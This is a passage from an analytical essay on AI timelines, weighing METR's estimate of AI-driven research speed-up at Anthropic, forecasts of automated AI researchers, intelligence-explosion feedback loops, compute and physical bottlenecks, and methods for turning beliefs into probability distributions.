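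The AI Futures Project nevertheless estimated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is 1 + (0.8 × 0.9), or 1.72, which is close to that estimate. The overall pace is uncertain, so the speed-up due to AI is too. With the same 80 percent share, an overall pace of 1.3 would imply a speed-up of 1.24 due to AI, and a pace of 3 would imply 2.6.

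Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in their group, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress even 1.7-fold by November. They estimate that the acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

### Why a 1.7-fold speed-up requires much more productive staff

Making every researcher 1.7 times as productive would make AI improve less than 1.7 times as fast, because progress also depends on things other than labour. Cotra works out the difference in two steps.

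First, AI improves through both larger training runs and better algorithms, and research staff mainly affect the algorithms. If algorithms normally contribute a share *s* of the growth in effective compute, and algorithmic progress becomes *a* times as fast while training compute grows as before, the overall pace becomes:

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*)

For the overall pace to double, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast if *s* is one half, or 2.5 times as fast if it is two thirds. Cotra considers values of *s* from one half to two thirds reasonable.

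Second, researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of each:

*a* = √(*L* × *C*)

Here *L* is the uplift to researchers' labour and *C* is experimental compute relative to its usual trend. If *C* stays at 1, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much effective labour.

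On these assumptions, staff who were 1.7 times as productive would speed up overall progress by only 15 to 20 percent. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, they would have to be roughly four to six times as productive.

The requirement also grows over time. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so AI has to help increasingly to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that doubling overall progress now requires an uplift of perhaps 10, meaning that each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, though she considers this figure very uncertain. Hiring ten times as many people would not achieve the same result, because large teams lose time to coordination.

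That is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, but far above other estimates. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6. If that applied to all research labour, the formulas above would give an overall speed-up of less than 1.2. Either AI became much more useful between the spring and the autumn, or something other than labour explains a good part of the acceleration.

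### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the group's timelines had barely changed. After the METR report, the group used several new methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research judgment keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
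| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on Epoch AI's index adds more research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | A software-only singularity happens | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | The simulations that match METR's findings are the realistic ones | February 2027 |

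The research-taste method is the most cautious in one respect, because it assumes that automation will not speed up progress any further. Its two dates differ only in whether the group allowed for uncertainty about the inputs. The labour-uplift method, which assumes exponential growth, gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think growth may be faster than that, but also that the staff's reports may be too generous.

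Anthropic's graph of automation levels shows the share of its research tasks that AI handles at each level of independence. Extrapolating from it doesn't require an estimate of how much faster staff work, but it does assume that the last and hardest tasks will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones. Using the uplift per index point, the group gets December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate, or July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago, because the whole speed-up would then have happened in twelve months. Davidson's model reaches superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that the feedback loop will start, so it isn't evidence that it will.

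The earliest date comes from the group's full model, using only the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of these runs reach a SAR by February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the first runs.

Filtering keeps only unusual runs here, though it is a sensible way to make a model agree with new data. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would show a speed-up of 1.7 or more. In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. That doesn't fit well with a test by Kinniment and colleagues, in which AI systems designed new evaluations for METR and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Anthropic's internal models may be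 better at this than public ones, but if they are not, the filtered runs have matched the speed-up for the wrong reason.

The filter also treats an uncertain measurement as a fact. A 4 percent chance that AI was speeding Anthropic up by at least 1.7 times is odds of 1 to 24. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report what it did if that speedup was real as if it wasn't. The odds would then become 10 to 24, or 29 percent. Someone who already suspected that the August model was wrong would have started above 4 percent and should end above 29 percent, but still short of certainty.

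The group tried to work out why its model's predictions had been so far off, but reached no strong conclusion. It published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned of possible modelling errors, which it thought very unlikely to change the main result. It ultimately judged that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and that TED-AI had a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The SAR forecast is reasonable if AI's contribution is as large as METR thinks. The TED-AI forecast also depends on how quickly a SAR would lead to TED-AI, which METR did not study.

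### The case for other causes

Tadepalli wrote the most detailed reply. His main objection concerns *C* in the formula above. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli cites a model by Greenblatt in which doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

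The simple formulas give nearly the same answer, between 1.21 and 1.28. In them, *L* and *C* are multiplied together, so doubling experimental compute halves the labour uplift needed for any given pace. An overall pace of 1.9 requires an uplift of about 5.5 to 8 if experimental compute is on trend, but only about 3 to 4 if it is twice the trend.

Tadepalli thinks an increase in experimental compute is extremely likely. When researchers become more productive, each experiment they run is worth more, so a sensible company gives them more chips. He therefore expects experimental compute to have mattered about as much as AI's help.

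A company can speed up AI progress by moving chips from other uses into experiments, but only until it runs out of chips to move. After that, experimental compute can grow only as fast as the company's total supply, so the pace of progress would level off. The feedback loop in the AI Futures Model needs that pace to keep rising. AI may deserve some credit for the initial speedup, because Anthropic would have moved the chips in response to what AI had done for its researchers, but that isn't enough to support the forecasts.

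Tadepalli's second objection is that the labour uplifts needed to explain METR's result are hard to believe. His earlier analysis used an uplift of 7, which gave an overall speed-up of about 1.6. He has since calculated that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experimental compute, than give up its best AI. He doubts the researchers would agree with either statement.

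OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent. He suspects that asking people for a multiple encourages exaggeration, since someone who reports being 12 times as productive would probably hesitate to say "1,100 percent more productive".

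This is a better question than asking people how much faster they feel, because it makes them compare AI with something they would miss. But Tadepalli's conversion probably understates the total uplift, because OpenAI asked about the advantage over GPT-5.2, which was already helping programmers, rather than over having no AI. If GPT-5.2 gave an uplift of 1.4, roughly the estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* for the start of 2026, the total would be about 1.8, still far from 7. Anthropic might also have got more out of its models than OpenAI did, though probably not four times as much.

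Tadepalli's third piece of evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. Many observers, including Tadepalli, no longer considered it a leading developer because they expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Its newest Gemini models have since done very well on benchmarks, although its own results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI assistance now mainly determined which company leads, Google DeepMind should have found it harder to catch up. This is the weakest of his three arguments because, as he concedes, the company may still be behind on unreleased models.

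Lifland and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection to self-reports, and several of their methods do not use self-reports. The argument about experimental compute affects more of their work, because the filtered model takes METR's estimate of AI's share as given. METR may have seen data on experimental compute that would answer Tadepalli's doubts. If it did, his doubts are reasonable based on the public version but could still be wrong.

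### How much of this was already visible

Mowshowitz changed his expectations only slightly after reading the METR report, because he thought its result had been obvious for some time. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's published description of Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the equivalent document for a later Haiku model put it at about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was mostly the same kind of measurement with newer internal models included. Mowshowitz had not expected the result to surprise so many people, including METR's staff and Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

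He is right that the direction of the news was public. Forecasters who moved their dates by a year or more in November should ask why they responded so much more to METR's estimate of 1.9 than to Anthropic's estimate of 1.7. One good answer is that they did not trust a company's account of itself. An AI company may gain from appearing to be far ahead, while METR, which had criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, had no such motive. On that view, METR made an existing claim more credible, which justifies a change of mind.

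But METR's confirmation was less independent than it looks, because the scores came from Anthropic. METR could check the company's analysis of them and question its staff, but it did not run the unreleased models through an index of its own. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. Tadepalli, who disagrees with him about how strong the evidence is, had the same worry.

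### How far one company's evidence can support a forecast

METR studied only Anthropic, but that is not a serious problem for forecasts of the first SAR. The first SAR needs only one developer, and if Anthropic is ahead, its pace matters more than the industry average. Evidence from a single company is much less useful for explaining the acceleration, because without a comparison nobody can separate the effect of AI from the effects of new staff, extra chips or a few good ideas. Repeating the study at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would help to separate these effects.

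Company revenue shows how an industry-wide trend can mislead in the opposite way. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This could have happened without either of the two main companies growing faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. METR avoids this problem by comparing Anthropic with its own past.

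The withheld evidence is a bigger problem. Readers can examine the index and its range of 1.1 to 2.9, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80 percent, the number that matters most to the AI Futures Project's forecast. Lorica reports that METR also found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Anyone who extends the trend through 2027 is relying on both judgments.

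An example with invented numbers shows how much the forecast depends on trusting METR's account. Suppose a SAR in 2027 is 70 percent likely if METR is right about AI's contribution and 15 percent likely if AI contributed much less. Someone who is 60 percent confident in METR's account should put the chance at 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 15, or 48 percent, which is close to Mowshowitz's estimate. Someone who is 30 percent confident should put it at about 32 percent. Both figures are too low to support the AI Futures Project's "likely", which would require more confidence in METR's account or a higher chance of a SAR if that account is right.

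Both answers are also far above the chances that most of these forecasters gave in the summer, and that increase seems justified. METR's staff saw the evidence, had no financial reason to exaggerate it, and were surprised by it. One year of scores from one company is too little evidence for more precise claims, such as a median of February 2027. A repeat of METR's study in the spring of 2027 could help distinguish the competing explanations. If Anthropic mainly moved more chips into experiments, its pace should level off near twice the old rate, but if AI is driving the acceleration, the study should find a pace well above that.

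## Whether automated AI research would lead to superintelligence

Someone could accept the forecasts of a SAR in 2027 but not expect superintelligence until around 2040. They might doubt that automated researchers would keep speeding up their own progress, or that the resulting systems would be good at much besides research, coding and mathematics.

Erdil mainly doubts the speed-up. In the software-only singularity he describes in Patel's discussion, the supply of both chips and real-world data would be roughly fixed. Progress would continue for many orders of magnitude before stopping, and ten years of progress might take six months. Economists have worked out the conditions under which such a feedback loop would sustain itself, and current estimates place AI research close to that threshold.

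### The returns parameter

Researchers usually describe the loop with a number called *r*, the returns to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a company can get from a given stock of chips, and cumulative research is all the research done so far. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But discoveries get harder to make, so a larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress.

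Suppose AI researchers have 100 units of past research to build on and do 100 more in 12 months, which doubles cumulative research. If *r* is 1.5, software becomes 2.8 times as efficient (2 to the power 1.5), and the workforce can now do 283 units a year. The next doubling requires 200 units, which takes 8.5 months. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce can do only 141 units a year, and the next doubling takes 17 months. The table continues the example, with the workforce growing only at the end of each doubling to keep the arithmetic simple.

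| *r* | First doubling of research | Second | Third | Fourth | Software efficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 64 times the start |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 4 times |

When *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. When it is below 1, progress continues but slows, and in this example software takes over seven years to become four times as efficient.

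If *r* stayed at 1.5 forever, software efficiency would become infinite after about three and a half years. Physical limits rule that out, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord adds that such growth requires the time for each trip round the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Large training runs now take three months or more. If each trip needed a run of that length, the loop could go round at most 12 times between the start of 2028 and the end of 2030. Companies might shorten the trip by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much they can improve it this way.

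### Estimates of the returns

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on *r*. Davidson, who now works at the research group Forethought, is a co-author, as are the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper cites central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90 percent intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only one lies entirely above 1.

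Averaging the three areas gives an *r* of about 1.4. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, and Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. With the other inputs unchanged, their formula gives about two and a half years for an *r* of 1.2 and about nine months for an *r* of 1.9.

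These estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Ho and Whitfill warn that work on the subject has relied on flawed data and models. They measured research effort by counting how many people had published papers. The data also come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, and some software improvements, such as the transformer, help much less in small training runs than in large ones. With a fixed stock of chips, *r* would probably be lower than this history suggests. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true figure could be higher.

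Another weakness of the standard model is that it treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore splits *r* into efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform.

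An intelligence explosion requires the returns on both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, more and more AI researchers have to wait for people to do the tasks AI can't. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, using METR's time horizons, and the returns on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happens in 49 percent of his simulations. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, it never happens, and in the fifth with the fastest, it happens 85 percent of the time.

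The 49 percent estimate is best read as a sign that the question is open. Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and training, and a shortage of chips for either purpose could only lower the estimate.

### Whether the loop is already too weak

Naam doubts that the loop can sustain itself, and estimates from current data that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. He thinks that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

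His chart of the loop's strength uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). They also conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but find a much smaller gap. They calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. If uplift rose from there to the fourfold figure that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, the gain was 9 percent per point. Reaching 15 percent would have required a roughly ninefold uplift.

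The two conclusions could differ largely because of how much one trusts the staff. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that the uplift was 1.6. If that is right, the gain was only about 3 percent per point, and the loop would need to be five times stronger, which is the bottom of Naam's range.

The best reply is that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. In tests at Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

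The staff's later polls also suggest a stronger feedback loop, though with the same risk of exaggeration. Reported uplift tripled from 4 to 12 between April and October. If the index rose at its usual pace of about 15 points a year, reported uplift grew by roughly 15 percent per point, which is about the threshold. If the pace had doubled by then, as METR's study suggests, reported uplift grew by only about 8 percent per point.

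Naam's calculation is a good reason to doubt that a self-sustaining explosion had begun by the autumn. It is weaker evidence about what would follow a SAR, because its data come from companies where people still direct much of the research, whereas the estimates of *r* concern a company that has automated all of its research.

Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it may later weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the system that are easiest to test until little improvement in them is possible. For example, if the programs that run on a company's chips already reach half their maximum efficiency, perfecting them can only double their speed. Further progress then depends on the parts that AI has not been improving.

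### Chips for experiments

With a fixed stock of chips, extra AI researchers would eventually spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Economists describe such limits with a parameter, *ρ*, that measures how well one input can replace another. If *ρ* is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. In that case, if labour and computing power are given equal weight, an unlimited supply of researchers using today's chips could speed up research by at most a factor of 2 to the power −1/*ρ*.

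| *ρ* | Greatest possible speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | About 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | About 100 times |
| −0.1 | About 1,000 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Studies of other industries estimate that *ρ* is between −1.2 and −0.15, and one estimate for American manufacturing is −0.4. If AI research resembled manufacturing, even perfect researchers could speed it up at most sixfold, and diminishing returns would then slow it down again.

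Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the industrial studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

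Davidson also argues that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. He points out that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which meant the world could run fewer experiments close to that size. This counts against the objection that only experiments of that size are informative. It is his most persuasive point, but the total supply of chips was growing throughout that decade, so it doesn't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

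He thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would allow at least a 32-fold speed-up. Allowing for the compute bottleneck, he gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion in which effective compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that much growth would take five years. Erdil's estimate of 10 to 20 percent covers only the next three years and so includes the risk that automation arrives late, which means their views of the loop itself may be closer than their estimates.

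Direct evidence from AI companies doesn't settle the question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and the two models gave different results. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but nobody knows whether this will keep working as training runs get larger.

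### Skills outside AI research

An explosion in AI research would not necessarily produce TED-AI. Tadepalli calls whether it would the main point of dispute about superintelligence. The AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research, while people with longer timelines often think it depends on collecting data from other fields. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position.

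Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve ever faster while AI's usefulness elsewhere grows at an ordinary pace. An AI working on machine learning can change a program and see the result quickly, but in biology it may have to wait for a slow, expensive and noisy experiment.

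Today's AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn, but Kokotajlo told Patel that such limitations "will melt away relatively quickly" once automated research accelerates. He expects the resulting AI to learn flexibly from all sorts of experience, which human learning shows is possible in principle. But his prediction depends on automated researchers finding a much better way for AI to learn, and Cunningham and colleagues suspect that such researchers would be weakest at major breakthroughs of this kind.

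Patel's argument relies less on a future breakthrough. He and his collaborators compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, using between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of chip time. Patel reports that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it more carefully and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers did this without being experts in the subjects the text covered, so he expects that automated researchers can do it too.

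The study is useful evidence about skills that people have already recorded extensively in writing. It is weaker evidence about a skill such as managing a difficult project, because filtering cannot recover records that nobody kept. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of even ordinary internet text will grow too slowly to support the present rate of progress.

A related objection is that much valuable work is hard to score. Cindy Wu, a reader to whom Patel replied, argued that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat on. Patel thinks suitable measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also notes that past advances spread well beyond their original tasks. For example, researchers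 invented the transformer for translation, but it also works for images.

He expects that, within a year of a system such as GPT-7 or GPT-8, AI will make as much progress as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That might not be enough for TED-AI, because by his own account GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot do his video editor's job. If another jump of the same size left similar gaps, companies would have superhuman researchers for some time before they had TED-AI. Because results so far have been uneven, this is the strongest objection to expecting TED-AI within months of a SAR. It is much weaker against a date of 2040, which leaves over a decade to collect the missing data.

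### From superintelligence to very fast growth

A superintelligence would still have to change the physical economy before output could double every year or two. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats software as one of several possible feedback loops in AI development. AI could also design better chips, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes a third loop in which AI and robots build more chips. A company can deploy better software almost at once, but new hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction projects that take years.

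80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a scenario in which a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run does the work of a human knowledge worker and earns $20 or even $200 an hour. That profit would lead companies to invest trillions of dollars in making more chips. The first such chips might well earn that much, but the price of knowledge work would fall as AI workers became plentiful.

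The formula used for experiments also gives a rough estimate of how much output could grow before factories and power stations had to multiply as well. If knowledge work earns a third of all income and *ρ* is −0.4, its value in American manufacturing, an unlimited supply of knowledge work would raise output to at most 2.8 times its present level, or about one and a half doublings.

Even the first doubling of output would take about 26 times as much knowledge work as people do now. If a billion people do such work, that means roughly 25 billion AI workers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if such systems needed no more computing power than today's. A software explosion could close that gap by doubling efficiency about ten times. If firms adopted superintelligence almost immediately,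 it could cause one very fast doubling of output, but further doublings would require far more physical capital.

Capital normally grows slowly. Suppose an economy's buildings, machines and power stations are worth three years of output, and it invests a quarter of its output each year. That adds about 8 percent a year to the stock, before wear and tear. Doubling the stock in two years would take about five times as much investment. Robots could help by making construction and manufacturing much cheaper, but only once they are capable and numerous. Erdil predicts that robots in 2027 will fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed. Building a chip factory would require far more capable robots.

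The arithmetic doesn't include new inventions, which could raise these limits. But Chan and colleagues caution that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because scientific experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and products have to comply with regulations.

Growth models show that an economic explosion is possible but don't predict when it would occur. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and three co-authors, who found that fast enough automation of software and hardware research could in principle cause one even if some tasks resist automation. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the feedback loops add up. In a hypothetical example, the software loop has a strength of 0.7, which is less than the 1 it needs to sustain itself, but the loop from higher revenue to more chips adds 0.4, bringing the total to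 1.1. The economists consider the economic loops slower than the software loop.

In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three. Like the economists who forecast normal American growth to 2030, they were probably picturing ordinary AI progress, so their answers are weak evidence about growth after superintelligence.

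Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, which is small compared with the hundreds of billions going into AI chips. A rush to build robot factories and power stations everywhere would probably provoke much more opposition, although governments that feared falling behind a rival might override it.

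### Consequences for 2030 and 2040

A singularity by the end of 2030 would leave little time for any of these steps. If a SAR arrived at the end of 2027 and *r* were 1.4, Chan and colleagues' calculation implies that AI progress would be ten times as fast as today by about the middle of 2029. That would leave a year and a half for firms to adopt the new systems and for the physical economy to respond. If *r* were 1.2, AI progress would not reach that speed until the second half of 2030.

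This route requires a SAR on time, a self-sustaining loop, progress that carries over to other skills, and an unusually quick response from industry and government. If each step has a 50 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all four happen is about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 41 percent. Someone can therefore be fairly confident about a SAR in 2027 and still consider a singularity by 2030 unlikely.

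The value of *r* matters much less to the forecast for 2040. If *r* is somewhat below 1, software alone will not cause an explosion, but companies can keep adding chips and collecting data from other fields. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. That pace can't continue until 2040 unless AI earns enough to pay for it, so revenue and electricity matter more to that forecast than the exact value of *r*. Factories that take three or four years to build could rule out a singularity by 2030 and still leave time for several rounds of construction before 2040.

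The blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about the loop but expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. He is forecasting what AI will be able to do, and economic growth could still lag behind.

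## Turning a belief into a probability distribution

Someone who has weighed the arguments about automated research, chips and factories may still only feel that a singularity by 2030 is unlikely but possible. To turn that feeling into a forecast, they need to define the event, choose dates, test the dates against imaginary bets and allow for different government policies. They can then consider other people's estimates, record the result and update it over time. Christiano's 2022 guess of 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040 is a good worked example because it gives two points on the same curve and has a known starting date.

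### Defining the event

Christiano's "1-2 year doubling times" is much clearer than "singularity", but people could still disagree about whether it had happened. A stricter definition would require the World Bank's figure for world output in some calendar year, after inflation, to be at least twice its figure for two years earlier. To meet this definition by the end of 2030, output in 2030 would have to be at least double that of 2028, so the boom would have to start by around the beginning of 2029. If the forecast were instead about when the doubling starts, a boom that began in late 2030 would still count. Christiano's forecast adds an average of 2.5 percentage points for each year of the 2030s, so the choice between dating the doubling by its start or its end changes his probability for 2040 by about 5 points.

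The question also needs a rule for cases where growth statistics are unreliable or missing. Statisticians measure real growth by comparing the prices of similar goods in different years, which becomes difficult if most goods are new. After an AI takeover, there might be nobody to publish national accounts. The forecaster should decide in advance whether such cases count and who will judge them.

Even a carefully written question can be ambiguous or have an answer that is hard to verify. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) wanted to know whether a new project to end colds and other respiratory infections would succeed, so he asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. A human superforecaster answered 5 to 10 percent, depending on how the ambiguous wording was interpreted. An AI system answered 7 percent but warned that nobody might be able to verify the result,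 because the United States does not routinely track colds.

### Choosing and testing the dates

Forecasters do best to choose the 10th percentile first, then the 90th, and the median last, because people who start from a central guess tend to keep the other dates too close to it. For the early date, a forecaster can write down how the event could happen so soon. For the late date, they can imagine that it is 2070 and the event has not happened, and explain why.

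Some forecasts also need a separate probability that the event never happens. LEAP's typical expert gave a 20 percent chance that the panel would not agree this century that AGI had arrived, so that forecast has no 90th percentile before 2100.

Imaginary bets are a good way to test a forecaster's probabilities. The forecaster compares two $1,000 bets. One pays if a singularity happens by the end of 2030, and the other pays if they draw a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 15 of them red. If they prefer the bag, they think a singularity by then is less than 15 percent likely. They can then change the number of red balls until they no longer care which bet they have. The test goes wrong if they imagine collecting the money after a singularity, when it might be worth very little, so they should imagine that somebody who already knows the answer will pay them today.

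Most people will find a range of numbers they can't choose between. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who would bet on an event at odds of 1 to 99 and against it at odds of 1 to 9. Their probability is somewhere between 1 and 10 percent. A range that wide is worth recording because it shows how little the final number should be trusted.

### The chance per year

Two cumulative probabilities are easier to examine after converting them into a hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens if it has not happened yet. If the hazard *h* stays constant, the probability *p* that the event happens within *t* years is:

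*p* = 1 − e^(−*ht*), so *h* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *t*

A 15 percent chance of a singularity in the eight and a half years from June 2022 to the end of 2030 implies a hazard of about 1.9 percent a year. Over the following ten years, the chance that no singularity has happened falls from 85 to 60 percent, which implies a hazard of about 3.5 percent a year. Christiano's estimates therefore imply that a singularity, if it hasn't already happened, is nearly twice as likely in a typical year of the 2030s as in one before then.

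This also shows how the forecast should change if time passes and the forecaster learns nothing else. At 1.9 percent a year, about 8 of the original 15 percentage points covered the period before December 2026. No singularity happened in that time, so the forecaster has to remove those 8 points and rescale the remaining 92 to add up to 100. The chance by the end of 2030 becomes 6.9 / 91.9, or 7.5 percent, and the chance by the end of 2040 becomes 31.9 / 91.9, or 35 percent. The percentiles in the next table also assume that the hazard stays at 3.5 percent after 2040.

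| | June 2022 | December 2026, with no other news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by end of 2030 | 15% | 7.5% |
| Chance by end of 2040 | 40% | 35% |
| 10th percentile | December 2027 | Autumn 2031 |
| Median | Early 2046 | Late summer 2048 |
| 90th percentile | 2092 | 2094 |

Uneventful years shift early dates the most. The 10th percentile moves by almost four years, while the other dates move by about two and a half.

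Christiano probably believed the hazard would rise over time rather than stay constant. He expected a long wait for AI to have a large impact and then a short wait for a singularity, which puts less of the probability on the first few years. If the hazard had risen steadily from zero in June 2022, 11 percent would remain for 2030. If he had put no probability on the years before 2027, the full 15 percent would remain. So the 7.5 percent is close to the lowest figure his 2022 forecast could reasonably imply today.

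His November 2026 estimate of a one-in-three chance within a year corresponds to a hazard of about 40 percent, roughly 21 times the earlier rate. The passage of time can't explain the increase, because it should have lowered the forecast. If both forecasts were for the same event, moving from 1.9 percent to 33 percent in a given year would take evidence about 26 times as likely if the event was coming that year as if it wasn't. Part of the change comes from new evidence, including METR's report. But the newer estimate is also for superintelligence instead of an economic upheaval, and it is conditional on nobody slowing development.

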